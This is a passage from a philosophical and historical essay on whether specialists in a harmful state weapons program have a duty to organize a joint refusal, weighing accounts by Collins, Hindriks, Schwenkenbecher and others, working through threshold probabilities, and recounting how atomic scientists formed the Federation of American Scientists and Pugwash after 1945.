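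The duty depends on having enough people to succeed. If the boat needs four adults, the three on the beach may each swim out for one child without failing in any duty. If it needs three, and one adult has already swum off to save her own child, another may refuse a request to try the boat, since only two remain.

Hindriks accepts that the adults are not a group agent, but he thinks they have a responsibility as a group that is not just the sum of their individual responsibilities. He therefore changes the first premise of the agency argument to allow collections of moral agents, as well as individual moral agents, to have responsibilities. He does so because no single adult can save all the children, but the adults can if they suitably combine their efforts. Whether they could have prevented the harm must therefore be judged for the adults together. So must whether they knew enough to act,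 since each must know that the others have seen the danger too. Each adult's duty to ask also makes sense only because the others have the same duty.

Still, the group's responsibility lasts only as long as enough individuals can act on it. If two of the three adults are injured while carrying the boat, the group is no longer responsible. A government, by contrast, stays responsible for handling an epidemic even when its prime minister falls ill.

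If the three adults agree to launch the boat and one deserts halfway, we blame the deserter and not the group, which raises the question of what the group's responsibility adds. Hindriks can answer that it explains why she had to stay, which an account of blame alone would not. That seems right, but it also means that someone deciding what to do needs to consider only her individual duties to ask, to agree and to act.

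The larger practical difference from Collins's 2013 account is how long the arrangement has to last. The adults on the beach need to cooperate for perhaps half an hour and don't need a constitution. People who want to stop a ten-year program would have to join forces again each time the staff changed, so they may do better to follow Collins and found a lasting organization.

### Schwenkenbecher's objection and Collins's reply

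Schwenkenbecher thinks Collins's three kinds of group are of little use. She describes a ride when her friend Jane fell off her horse. Schwenkenbecher handed her own reins to the third rider, Alice, checked on Jane, called an ambulance and walked to the road to meet it, while Alice minded the horses. Later a passing cyclist helped the paramedics carry the stretcher.

The riders had settled when and where to ride by talking, which probably made them a collective. Suppose they had not been one. On Collins's account, if Schwenkenbecher and Alice had then divided the tasks by exchanging glances, they would have been a coalition. Each would have had only a coordination duty, and nobody would have had the duty to help Jane. If Schwenkenbecher had told Alice to take the horses and Alice had done so, they would have become a collective with a duty of its own. Schwenkenbecher doubts that a few words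 make so much moral difference. The cyclist is also a problem for Collins's account. He was merely part of a combination when he arrived, so he should have asked only what he could best do by himself, yet he seems to have seen what everyone together should do and joined in.

Schwenkenbecher proposes that we ask what the people involved know and can reasonably expect of one another. She recommends we-reasoning when joint action is people's best moral bet on the evidence. It often is when cooperation is the normal thing to do, or when others have shown some willingness, such as by taking the lead and handing out tasks.

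Collins replies that we cannot ask what the agents know until we have settled who the agents are, since a group may be one of them. She adds that talking alone does not make people a collective, because the members must be committed to following a procedure, have some input into it, and be able to act as the group when they carry out its results. If the riders were already a collective, the group's duty began when Jane came off her horse, before anybody said anything. A collective's members also have different duties, because they must work through its procedure and not simply do their part in the best joint outcome.

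Each of them seems to be right about a different stage. Before the specialists organize, what each should do depends almost entirely on what they know about one another, and it makes little difference whether we call them a combination or a coalition. Afterwards, the group's procedure can change what a member ought to do. Suppose 60 specialists form an association and vote to put off a walkout until the spring. One of them thinks walking out now would be better, and suspects most of the others would follow her. If she considers only the best joint outcome, she may have reason to walk out, but on Collins's account, her duty is to reopen the question in the association.

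The two also disagree about whether individual duties can replace joint ones. Collins thinks they can, because she reads "the strangers ought to save the swimmer" as a claim about each stranger. Björnsson objects that on this reading the statement is true whenever the strangers have the right coordination duties, which makes it hard to deny that the group has a duty in the sense we meant. He also points out that the individual duties depend on facts about the group, such as what it can achieve and how well placed it is. Collins's explanation therefore still relies on the group, even if the group has no duty. She could accept this, since one person's duty can depend on facts about things that have no duties.

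In a commentary that Collins answers, Olle Blomberg suggests that each person on the beach can deliberate from the group's point of view, so that "you ought to save the swimmer", addressed to all of them, can guide each one's thinking. Collins replies that she could also deliberate from her dog's point of view about what the dog ought to do, and that would not give the dog a duty. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people on the beach can carry out their conclusion by their own decisions, while the dog has no part in Collins's reasoning. But Collins is right that only individuals have decided anything.

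### When has someone done enough?

Whether a step is enough depends partly on what it is meant to achieve. For Collins, it must be an attempt to get other people to act on their reasons or, if such attempts would be pointless unless others also made them, a signal that one is willing. For Hindriks, the natural step is a direct question to someone who could help. Kahn describes sensible actions that raise the chance that there will be a group able and willing to deal with the problem, which could include pressing an existing body to act. All three would probably accept an invitation to a meeting, but none would accept a general remark that someone ought to do something.

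None of them says how many steps are enough. The program with 200 specialists and a threshold of 51 gives some idea of what an answer would depend on. Suppose that one specialist sets out to find 50 others, that nobody will refuse without being asked, and that a quarter of the people she asks will agree. If she asks ten colleagues, she can expect two or three recruits. If she asks all 199, she has about an even chance of reaching 50. If a third agree, she is almost certain to succeed by asking everyone, and if a fifth agree, her chance is only about one in twenty. (These figures assume that people answer independently, which colleagues seldom do.)

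Before she starts asking, a contributor cannot know what proportion of the others would agree. Twenty conversations would probably show her whether nearly everyone or nearly nobody agrees, but would not reliably distinguish a fifth from a third. Someone who gives up after two polite refusals has learned very little, and it is hard to see how she could have done enough. If each recruit asks others, each person soon needs to ask far fewer people, so one person may have done enough after the handful of conversations it takes to recruit somebody who will carry on.

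Kahn argues that we should judge people on the steps they take themselves, because no individual can control whether a collective forms. If the whole unorganized group were responsible, those who had worked hardest to organize it would share the blame when it failed, which she thinks unfair. On this view, a specialist who made a reasonable effort, rather than giving up early, has discharged her duty even if the program goes ahead. The same seems to follow from Hindriks's account if the specialist asked everyone who could help and too few agreed.

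A specialist who tries and fails to organize her colleagues is not necessarily excused for everything else she does. Kahn is writing about structural injustice, harm that arises from the ordinary workings of a whole society, and she starts from the fact that we cannot reasonably expect people to stop contributing to it. She proposes the duty to organize as a precaution for people in that position. A specialist in a weapons laboratory can usually resign, so even after doing all she could to organize her colleagues, she may still have to ask whether she should go on working there.

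A person may also have no duty to try when her attempt could never have worked. Björnsson imagines that you, Kim and Jo could save a swimmer only by acting together, but Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did. You have no evidence of either fact. Collins's account implies that you have a duty to signal your willingness, because the duty depends on what the three of you can do, not on how the others would respond. Björnsson finds this implausible because it would be odd to regret having kept quiet if you later learned the truth. He and Collins both treat regret as a sign that someone has failed in a duty.

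The objection is strongest in hindsight. Beforehand, you do not know that Kim and Jo would refuse, and you would find out by signaling. A specialist in the same position has good reason to speak to a colleague she trusts, even if it later turns out that she had no duty to.

The hardest question may be who has to go first. In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) describes three friends who come across a broken-down car that will move only if all three push. Two of them dislike the driver and refuse to help. The third has no duty to push alone, since that would be useless. Lawford-Smith concludes that she has at best a conditional duty to push if the others do or signal that they are willing.

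If every duty were conditional in this way, 200 people could wait forever without anyone doing wrong, because nobody would have given the signal that the others needed. Collins avoids this problem in *Beyond Individualism* by arguing that each of us has a duty to let others know that we are ready to coordinate, because people who coordinate can do more good than the same people acting separately. Hindriks avoids it too, since his duty to approach others does not depend on their speaking first.

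On both accounts, the duty to make the first move falls on everyone who sees the problem. That is fair, but people can easily leave a shared duty to someone else. It may help that very few people have to act at the start. Lawford-Smith argues that one individual can set the goals and the procedure for assigning roles, as long as at least two people intend to be guided by them and somebody assigns the roles. Two specialists could therefore found an association. It could not stop the program, so it would not yet be the collective that Collins's duty aims at, but the next person they approached would have something to join.

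### What one specialist would have to do

Suppose a specialist reads an internal assessment and becomes convinced that the program will do great harm. According to Collins's 2013 account, the specialist should find out whether any existing body can stop the program. If none can, she should show the assessment to colleagues who may lawfully see it, explain why she thinks they all have reason to act, and propose a body that could decide on a joint refusal and survive a change of staff. Once that body exists, she should do the work it assigns her and complain if it does nothing.

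Her duties under the 2019 account change as she learns more about her colleagues.

| Her situation | Kind of group | What she should presume | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows nothing of her colleagues' doubts | Combination | Only what her evidence supports | Sound out colleagues and give them reasons |
| She and eleven others have told one another that they want the program stopped | Coalition | The other eleven will do their part | Do her own part, such as approaching everyone in her laboratory |
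| The twelve have agreed to decide by majority vote | Collective | The members will follow the vote | Make proposals, vote, carry out her tasks and press the group to act |

Throughout, she should presume that the remaining 188 will keep working until she has some reason to think otherwise.

Hindriks's account gives her fewer tasks, and they come in a definite order:

- Make sure that colleagues know about the danger, and that they know that the others know.
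- Ask each person who could help whether they will take part in a joint refusal.
- Agree if somebody else asks her, provided that the refusal needs her and is likely to succeed.
- Refuse along with the others once enough have agreed.

Schwenkenbecher would have her first ask what the 200 could best do together, then work out her own part from the answer. If two senior colleagues have already turned down promotion and everyone knows why, she may have enough evidence to act without a meeting. If she doesn't, the most useful thing she can do is produce some, perhaps by taking the lead.

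She also belongs to collectives she did not help found. Collins counts powerful and wealthy states among the groups that have duties, and thinks citizens should help their state do more of what it should. If the state has a duty not to build the system, the specialist should use whatever role she has within the state, for example by sending an objection up the chain of command or writing to her representative, in addition to meeting any duty to her colleagues.

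If she does found an association, she should be open about how it will work. Gendreau worries that Collins says too little about what people must know before they count as committed to a group's procedure. Gendreau imagines a leader who sincerely decides for the group, but by rolling dice. A member who would leave if she knew this hardly seems bound by the results. A colleague who signs up for a joint refusal without knowing who will call it, or how, is in much the same position, so the founder should settle those questions before asking anyone to join.

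## What if the others refuse, disagree or cannot be trusted to follow through?

When a specialist proposes a joint refusal, her colleagues may well say no. Some won't take the risk, some think the program is right, and others agree with her but doubt that enough people would follow through. What she owes next depends on their reasons.

### When others will not do their part

Aas works through the problem of refusal with a towing company that has agreed to tow a car. The owner must supply a truck and a lot, the dispatcher must take the call, and the driver must hitch up the car. If each had an unconditional duty to do their part, the driver would have to hitch up the car even when the owner had provided nowhere to take it, which would be pointless. But if each had a duty only when the others were doing their parts, and nobody cared about the job, they could all leave the car where it was without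 doing wrong.

Robert Goodin (2012), in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, rejects that second result. He argues that my own unwillingness to do what I ought to do never excuses me. Other people's unwillingness can, if the task needs them and I would do my part if they did theirs. When everyone is unwilling, nobody meets that last condition, so they cannot excuse one another. If 200 specialists each give the other 199 as their reason for staying, only those who would have joined a refusal are excused.

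Lawford-Smith proposed that members of a group with an obligation must either do their part or reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas thinks reasonable belief is not enough. In a second version of his example of Caligula's bodyguards, each guard reasonably believes that the others are decent and would join an attempt if it looked promising enough, but many would in fact falter. No guard can be sure of success, so nobody acts. On Aas's view, the guards who were ready to join did all they had to do and those who would have faltered did not, even though they all had the same beliefs and none of them acted. He holds that reasonable doubt about the others excuses a member only if she also has the readiness that his definition of a group obligation requires.

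Two specialists who equally doubt their colleagues' courage may still differ morally, because one would sign if 50 colleagues signed tomorrow and the other would look for a new reason not to. Outsiders can't easily tell them apart, and people probably misjudge their own readiness to sign too.

One reply is that a duty nobody can fulfill is pointless. Hindriks (2022) develops a version of this in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*. Three hikers meet a fourth who is dying of dehydration and will survive only if all three give her their remaining water. One refuses, and nothing will change his mind. Hindriks thinks the other two may keep their water, since giving it up would be futile. In his view, the refusal does not justify their inaction, but it is one of the circumstances that determine what they must do, just as it would be if the refuser had already drunk his water. The refuser still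 has a duty to give his water, because the other two would give theirs if he did.

This works less well if two of the hikers refuse. Neither could save her by changing his mind alone, so by Hindriks's principle neither seems to have a duty to give up his water. Each refusal then excuses the other, which Goodin rejects. Hindriks can point out that many people are only provisionally unwilling, and that those who could persuade them may have a duty to do so, which he calls a duty to mobilize. But if both refusers are beyond persuasion, his account gives neither a duty to give up his water. Aas's account still requires each of them to be ready to give it up. Each can be ready whatever the others do, so the account also answers the complaint about idle duties.

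Other people's refusals excuse the specialists less than they excuse the hikers. Schwenkenbecher distinguishes strict joint necessity, where an outcome needs everyone available, from wide joint necessity, where more people are available than it needs. The rescue needs every hiker, so one refusal makes it impossible. In a program with 200 specialists, where 51 acting together could stop it, 150 would have to refuse before stopping it became impossible, and a few refusals don't show that so many will.

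### Colleagues who think the program is right

The hiker keeps his water because he believes that giving it away would only prolong the woman's suffering, not because he is selfish. Hindriks supposes that one of the others is a physician who knows the hiker is wrong, and thinks the physician should use this knowledge to change the hiker's mind. Disagreements about a state program are seldom so easy to resolve. Two specialists may agree about what a weapon can do but disagree about whether a rival state is close to building one, and much of the evidence may be unavailable to both.

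Unlike the indifferent towing crew, a colleague may be someone who would refuse to take part if he thought the program was wrong. On Hindriks's account, a person has a duty to join others only if he has adequate reason to believe that the outcome matters and that his contribution would help. If the evidence available to this colleague doesn't support the specialist's view, he has no duty to join her, even if she turns out to be right. He has less of an excuse if he declined to read the assessment because he suspected what was in it. The specialist owes him an explanation of her reasons and should listen fairly to his.

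In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Goodin argues that we have no general duty to help others do their duty, but that we do have one to let them do it. We owe this mainly to the people the other person's duty concerns. So if the specialist ought to refuse, her colleagues owe it to the program's potential victims not to stop her.

A colleague who believes in the program doesn't think that a contributor who objects to it has a duty to refuse. He may even say that her refusal prevents him from doing his own duty to finish the work. Goodin's distinction between helping and letting suggests an answer. She may stop helping him by withdrawing her labor, but she may not stop him from working by sabotaging his equipment. If 51 people refuse together, they are still only withdrawing help, even though the remaining 149 cannot keep to the schedule without them. Both sides can accept this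 rule while still disagreeing about the program.

Someone who may be mistaken has a reason to hesitate before recruiting others, since she could spread her mistake. But the need for 51 refusals gives some protection. Suppose the program is harmless and each of the 200 specialists, judging alone, has a 15% chance of wrongly concluding that it is harmful. The chance that at least 51 make this mistake is less than one in ten thousand. If the program is harmful and each specialist has a 30% chance of recognizing this, the chance that at least 51 do is about 93%.

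Needing others to agree doesn't protect against one person's mistake if people copy one another. If 40 people sign because a colleague they admire has signed, their names add almost no evidence beyond hers. A specialist who takes her own fallibility seriously can still recruit, but she should share her evidence as well as her conclusion, include the best case for the program, and ask people to decide before they see who else has signed. If well-informed colleagues remain unconvinced, she should count that against her view, though perhaps not heavily when their salaries depend on the program.

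### When people agree but do not trust one another

Suppose 60 of the specialists think the program is wrong, and each would refuse to work on it if she were sure that at least 50 others would too. None of them is sure, so all 60 go on working. This is an assurance problem, because each is willing to share the sacrifice but afraid of making it alone.

The standard model of this problem is the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters choose separately what to hunt. In the version used by Blomberg and Petersson in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, hunting hare is worth 2 to a hunter whatever the other does. Hunting stag is worth 3 to each if both do it and nothing to a hunter who does it alone. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either can expect 1.5 from stag and 2 from hare, so she hunts hare. Stag is the better choice only if she thinks the other is more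 than two-thirds likely to join her. Thinking about each other's reasoning may make cooperation less likely, since a hunter who sees that her partner is making the same calculation will expect him to choose hare.

If a specialist values a successful refusal at 3, her present job at 2 and a failed refusal at nothing, she too needs to be more than two-thirds sure of success before she refuses. If she thinks each of the other 199 will join independently with the same probability, that probability has to be just over 0.26. At 0.25, she has only about an even chance of success, so she stays at work. Small differences in what people believe about their colleagues can therefore decide whether anybody refuses.

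Schwenkenbecher says in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) that small groups often succeed by continually reassuring one another, while members of larger, unstructured groups often have no direct contact and may not know who else belongs. In East Germany, where she grew up, high stakes and pervasive surveillance made it hard to organize resistance. She writes that the protests of 1989 took off only once there was a critical mass of people.

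### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only if a stated number of others make it too. The 60 doubters could sign a statement such as "I will stop work on 1 March if at least 51 of us have signed by then." If only 30 sign, nobody has to stop work. In the Stag Hunt, this is like letting a hunter who finds herself alone go back for a hare, so she gets 2 instead of 0. If signing has no drawbacks of its own and people keep their promises, a doubter can only gain by signing.

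The wording of a pledge matters. Aas reports Goodin's argument that "I will if you will" may not be enough to produce action even when everyone is willing, because two people can each wait forever for the other to act without breaking any promise. Rachar discusses a theory on which people form a shared intention by exchanging conditional intentions of this kind, and notes the objections that these may not be real intentions and cannot explain what the parties then owe one another. A good pledge avoids the waiting problem by making the duty depend on how many people have signed, which can be counted, rather than on whether others have already stopped work. It also contains an explicit promise, so what the signers owe one another does not rest on their intentions alone.

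Lawford-Smith and Collins would have people signal their willingness to act, then act only once enough others have signaled. Hindriks objects that this condition on the duty to act is too strict. He argues that a person may have to contribute when the prospect of success is good enough, and that even a low prospect can be good enough.

Pledges have at least three weaknesses in a state program:

- **Enforcement.** Nobody can compel the signers to stop work on 1 March. If exactly 51 have signed, a single defector is enough to defeat the refusal, and the other 50 may already have lost their jobs. Even if each signer were 99% certain to keep her word, all 51 would do so only about 60% of the time.
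- **Secrecy.** Signers need to know how many others have signed, but staff on a classified program may be unable to explain their reasons lawfully, let alone circulate a list. A trusted outsider could hold the names and announce only the total. The signers would then have to take the total on trust, and the sponsor could have loyal employees sign and stay at work.
- **Retaliation.** An open list tells the sponsor whom to dismiss. If the first 15 signers lose their posts to replacements before anyone else has signed, the organizers lose their keenest members, and everyone else learns what signing costs. The pledge then no longer protects the people who sign first, which was the point of making it conditional.

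Sealed names reduce the danger of retaliation and make verification harder, so the organizers have to choose which of the two they fear more.

Aas's discussion of the German army suggests that people may also have duties to remove such obstacles. He supposes that an old code of honor helped keep officers from signaling that they would join a plot, because it forbade the lies they needed to get around the secret police. If each officer could have given up that code, he says, the army was perhaps able to act after all, unless the danger was too great to ask it of them. The specialists might similarly have a duty to find a lawful and private way to talk, or to get legal advice about what they may tell each other.

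### The chance of reaching 51

Suppose that each of the 200 specialists joins the refusal with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them join is

C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*)

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people from 200. To find the chance of reaching the threshold, we add up this expression for every *k* from 51 to 200. If *p* is 0.2, the term for exactly 51 is about 1.1%, the term for 52 is about 0.8%, and the terms go on shrinking, for a total of about 3.5%. If *p* is 0.3, the total is about 93%. The jump is so large because the number who join seldom strays far from its average. With *p* at 0.2 the average is 40 and the typical deviation is about 6, so 51 is unusually high. With *p* at 0.3 the average is 60, and 51 is unusually low.

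This matters for what one person can achieve by persuading others. Suppose everyone starts at 0.2, and a specialist raises some of the 200, including herself, to certainty while the rest stay at 0.2.

| People certain to refuse | Chance that at least 51 refuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 85% |

Her own firm decision adds about one percentage point. If she also persuades nine colleagues to do the same, the ten together add almost 30. Persuasion adds most when the group is close to the threshold. If everyone else has a 0.25 chance of refusing, turning one more waverer into a certain refuser adds about five points.

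But colleagues don't decide independently. They read the same news, hear the same rumors and watch what the senior people do. Suppose there is an even chance that the mood turns against the program. If it does, everyone's probability is 0.3, and if it doesn't, everyone's is 0.1. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of reaching 51 is now a little under one in two instead of 3.5%. Shared influences can also lower the chance of success. If the two moods give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, but the chance of success falls from 93% to about 50%.

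When too few people would almost certainly join if each decided independently, an event that makes everyone more likely to join at once does more than recruiting staff one by one. A respected scientist's declaration that she would sign may have this effect, as may a leaked accident report. A specialist who is organizing colleagues may therefore do better to spend a month convincing one such scientist than to hold twenty conversations with people who have no influence on others. The drawback is that people who respond to the same influence can also make the same mistake.

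Similar arithmetic shows that a higher threshold guards against defectors but is harder to reach. Suppose each signer keeps her promise with probability 0.8. A pledge that takes effect at 51 signatures is almost certain to fail if exactly 51 people sign. If it takes effect at 70, at least 51 people will stop work about 94% of the time. But if each of the 200 signs with probability 0.3, the chance of getting 70 signatures is only about 7%. Organizers need to know how many people are willing to sign and how reliable they are, and both are hard to find out before the day.

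### How much cost the duty can demand

Hindriks argues that a person has a duty to contribute only if her act raises the probability of success by enough, the total probability is high enough, and she has adequate reason to believe both. What counts as enough depends on what is at stake and how much the act would burden her. He compares searching a shopping mall for a child's lost teddy bear with searching it for a missing child. After an hour, the chance of success may be equally small in both cases. People may then give up on the bear, but it would be outrageous to give up on the child. Even the search for the child need not go on forever, and a couple who have been helping for hours may go home to feed their own children.

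The burden of organizing grows in stages. Reading an assessment or talking to a trusted colleague takes little effort, so even a modest chance of preventing a grave harm is enough to require it. Signing a sealed conditional pledge is a somewhat greater burden. Resigning alone may end a contributor's career and, when everyone else is at 0.2, raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. Parfit's reasoning about voting implies that even this small increase could justify almost any sacrifice if the program would kill thousands, but Hindriks also considers whether the total chance of success is high enough and whether morality can demand the sacrifice. On his account, she may therefore have to recruit others before she has any duty to resign.

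Being ready to act can also be demanding. Aas warns against treating conditional intentions as undemanding, because whether I should intend to do something under a condition depends on whether I would have good enough reason to do it if the condition were met. A specialist who could never reasonably be asked to risk prison has no duty to be ready to risk it, however many others are ready. But if prison would be unlikely once enough others joined, she may have to be ready to act with them.

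Philosophers disagree about whether she must do more because others do less. Hindriks discusses Liam Murphy's view that people who comply should not have to do or bear more than they would if everyone complied. If all 200 refused, the sponsor could hardly prosecute them all, so by Murphy's standard the 51 who do refuse would not have to accept heavy penalties. Anja Karnein objects that unfairness among those who share a duty is a matter between them, while what they owe third parties depends on the actual circumstances, including other people's inaction. Karnein seems right about easy rescues, where nobody should let a child drown because the other bystanders are shirking. Her objection is harder to accept when doing one's duty means years in prison, but in that case the severity of the penalty matters more than its unfairness.

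The specialists also contribute to the harm. In Kahn's version of the duty to organize, contributors must organize to prevent harms they would otherwise keep helping to create. Most people think we must give up more to avoid doing harm than to prevent harm done by others, and a specialist's claim to a salary for harmful work is weak compared with the victims' claim to their lives. That makes it easier to demand that specialists give up their jobs than their liberty.

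Not everyone has to bear the same burden. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares collective duties to the statement that taxpayers must together pay for public spending, which doesn't specify how much each of them owes. Similarly, saying that the 200 must produce 51 refusals leaves open who should refuse, which is a question of fair distribution. Hindriks cites Thomas Scanlon's view that when there are more people than the task needs, some may hold back as long as a fair mechanism decides who. A lottery would be fair in one sense, but it might pick an employee with a sick parent and no savings. The specialists could instead ask for volunteers with good prospects elsewhere and have the rest pay into a fund that supports them. But if only 51 refuse, the sponsor has to win back only one of them.

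## What did atomic scientists build after 1945, and did it restrain governments?

Some of the people who built the atomic bomb did organize, first in the United States and later across the Cold War divide. They started too late to prevent the bomb. By the autumn of 1945, the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built it, had achieved its goal, and the United States had dropped two bombs on Japan. But nobody had yet settled who would control atomic energy or whether other states would build bombs too.

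### The atomic scientists' lobby

In the autumn of 1945, about a thousand project scientists at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Hanford, Chicago and other sites began to organize and to discuss what the new weapon meant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message*. In November, a group made up almost entirely of rank-and-file researchers in their twenties and thirties founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon changed "Atomic" to "American." Early in 1946 it opened a headquarters in Washington to coordinate local groups that, according to its *The Legacy of the Federation of American Scientists*, had sprung up spontaneously at universities and research facilities.

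People who already worked together formed an association at their own site, and the federation then linked these associations, which could already make decisions. The founders therefore never had to recruit a whole profession at once. Organizing this way is much easier than finding sympathizers one by one among thousands of strangers.

Meanwhile, Congress was deciding who would run atomic energy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the first bill gave great power to a full-time administrator and a deputy. Both would normally be civilians, but the president could appoint military officers if he declared a security threat. The bill moved quickly in the House but stalled in the Senate, where opponents thought it could lead indirectly to military control. They also objected that it barely addressed peaceful uses. Opponents included scientists and other workers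 from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

Federation members led by Willie Higinbotham explained atomic energy to members of Congress and their staffs. *Newsweek* called them the "reluctant lobby." Congress eventually passed a different bill, introduced by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

In *Our History*, the federation claims to have been "instrumental" in passing the act. The claim is plausible because the scientists understood a subject that was new to almost everyone in Congress and could point to a specific fault in the first bill, although organizations often overstate their own influence and senators could dislike military control for their own reasons.

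The federation and its British counterpart, the Atomic Scientists' Association, also called for international control of nuclear weapons to prevent an arms race, as Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) recount in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. No international body took control, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The scientists had helped to put the American program under a civilian commission, but the commission kept making weapons and went on to develop the hydrogen bomb.

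### Eleven signatures

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, far more than its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout came down on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. The crew fell ill and one man died. Newspapers around the world covered the accident, and scientists began to challenge official claims that fallout posed little danger to health.

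Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist working in Britain, founded the Atomic Scientists' Association. He had quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience, as Physics Today's *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* notes, and by the 1950s he was studying the health effects of fallout. His resignation did not slow the project, and he had much more effect afterward as an organizer.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted scientists from both sides of the Cold War to sign a single warning. He drafted it closely with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist who was acting president of the Communist-led World Federation of Scientific Workers. Albert Einstein agreed to sign in a letter dated 11 April 1955, a week before he died. According to McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto*, Russell found the letter waiting at his hotel in Paris and was then able to collect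 nine other signatures. In the earlier arithmetic about refusals, one admired person's public commitment could do more than many separate conversations, and Einstein's signature seems to have had that effect.

The other nine were Max Born, Cecil Powell and Rotblat from Britain, Percy Bridgman, Hermann Muller and Linus Pauling from the United States, Joliot-Curie from France, Hideki Yukawa from Japan, and Leopold Infeld from Poland. Nine of the eleven signatories, counting Russell and Einstein, had won Nobel Prizes. Infeld had not, but his signature was important because he came from a Communist country. No Soviet scientist signed.

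*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to find peaceful ways to settle their disputes. It also called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to appraise the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, but it did not ask them to stop working on weapons. Even so, Joliot-Curie attached a note with words he wanted to add. A more demanding text would probably have lost signatures on one side or the other.

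Russell read out the manifesto at a press conference in London on 9 July 1955. Rotblat, the youngest signatory, chaired the event. According to Pugwash, the organization that grew out of the manifesto, Russell had feared a "damp squib," but the world's media were intensely interested.

### How Pugwash worked

The conference that the manifesto called for took two years to arrange. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes the delay to organizational and political difficulties. Russell insisted that the meeting be politically neutral and be seen as neutral, which ruled out any link with Joliot-Curie's federation. Money was short as well. Karnofsky (2019), summarizing an Urban Institute study in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, describes letters to wealthy people that brought small contributions and refusals. Eventually the shipowner Aristotle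 Onassis and the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton each offered to pay, on condition that he could choose the place.

The scientists accepted Eaton's offer. In July 1957, twenty-two of them from ten countries met at his estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Four came from the Soviet Union, according to Kraft and Sachse (2020) in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. The organization took the village's name.

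The rules of the Pugwash conferences made it possible for people from rival states to talk. Scientists took part as individuals, so nobody officially spoke for a government. They held their discussions in private, and afterward the organizers published a statement of the main findings and recommendations. A Continuing Committee, first chaired by Bertrand Russell, invited the participants and chose the topics and places. It began with five members and by 1958 had nine, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union.

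From the beginning, Pugwash aimed to influence governments, let scientists communicate with one another, and educate the public. In practice it focused heavily on the first two. Participants were supposed to take ideas home and pass them on quietly through their political contacts. American and British leaders therefore sought out Western scientists with ties to the establishment, who could reach officials and also made Pugwash look less left-wing.

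Rotblat ran much of this. He became secretary in 1957 and secretary general in 1959, and held the committee's only permanent seat until 1973. He kept costs down by holding conferences next to major scientific congresses, so that people already traveling could attend both. The committee also encouraged national groups, which numbered ten by 1962 and thirty by 1971. About 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967.

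Anticommunists used Eaton's 1960 Lenin Peace Prize and his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to attack Pugwash. The committee cut its ties with him, and its finances suffered. The American group estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963, but its income in 1964 was only $21,000. Sachse sees the American scientists' efforts to distance themselves from Eaton as an example of one country's domestic politics shaping a supposedly transnational body.

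### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash Dialogue Across Divides* (2025) says the Pugwash conferences are widely credited with laying the foundations for this treaty and several later ones. In a 1972 report, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, listed six agreements, including the test ban, that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals. Evangelista (2023) reproduces the list in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*.

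Millionshchikov had reason to exaggerate, because he was writing to persuade the Soviet authorities to keep supporting his group. Karnofsky reports that people closely involved in the negotiations also gave Pugwash direct credit. Their testimony is better evidence than a funding request, but it doesn't show whether the treaty would have come about without the conferences.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista examined that question in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, drawing on Soviet archives that included Communist Party and foreign ministry papers. According to a review in Physics Today, he traces in detail how Khrushchev's approach to a test ban evolved and argues that transnational movements could influence even a totalitarian state. Any such influence had to overcome considerable resistance, because both governments tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

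In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023), the historian Lawrence Wittner names a different go-between for the treaty: Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of the campaign group SANE. Wittner describes Cousins shuttling between President Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months after November 1962. Cousins eased Khrushchev's suspicions, persuaded Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech at American University, and helped write it. Negotiations began in Moscow in July 1963. Wittner credits the treaty to the nuclear disarmament campaign, a mass movement much larger than Pugwash.

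In 2019 the historian John Krige, reviewing a collection on Pugwash in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, complained that it had not examined whether the scientists' emphasis on fallout affected the drafting and signing of the treaty. He pointed out that even the State Department's short history of the treaty connects its origins with growing public attention to fallout. Scientists, including Rotblat, had helped to draw that attention, but mostly by contradicting official statements in public rather than through private talks between experts.

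In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel counts the test ban treaty among his examples of scientists' influence, and adds that politicians are more likely to listen when the public is engaged. His point fits the test ban. Scientists supplied evidence about fallout, campaigners turned it into political pressure, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had their own reasons to reach an agreement. Pugwash may have helped, but the evidence doesn't show that it was decisive. The treaty allowed underground tests, so both governments could go on developing new weapons.

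### Missile defense and the treaty of 1972

Historians can trace the influence of Pugwash in more detail for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two systems each for defending against nuclear missiles, one around the capital and one at a missile launch site. The two countries reduced the limit to one system each in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

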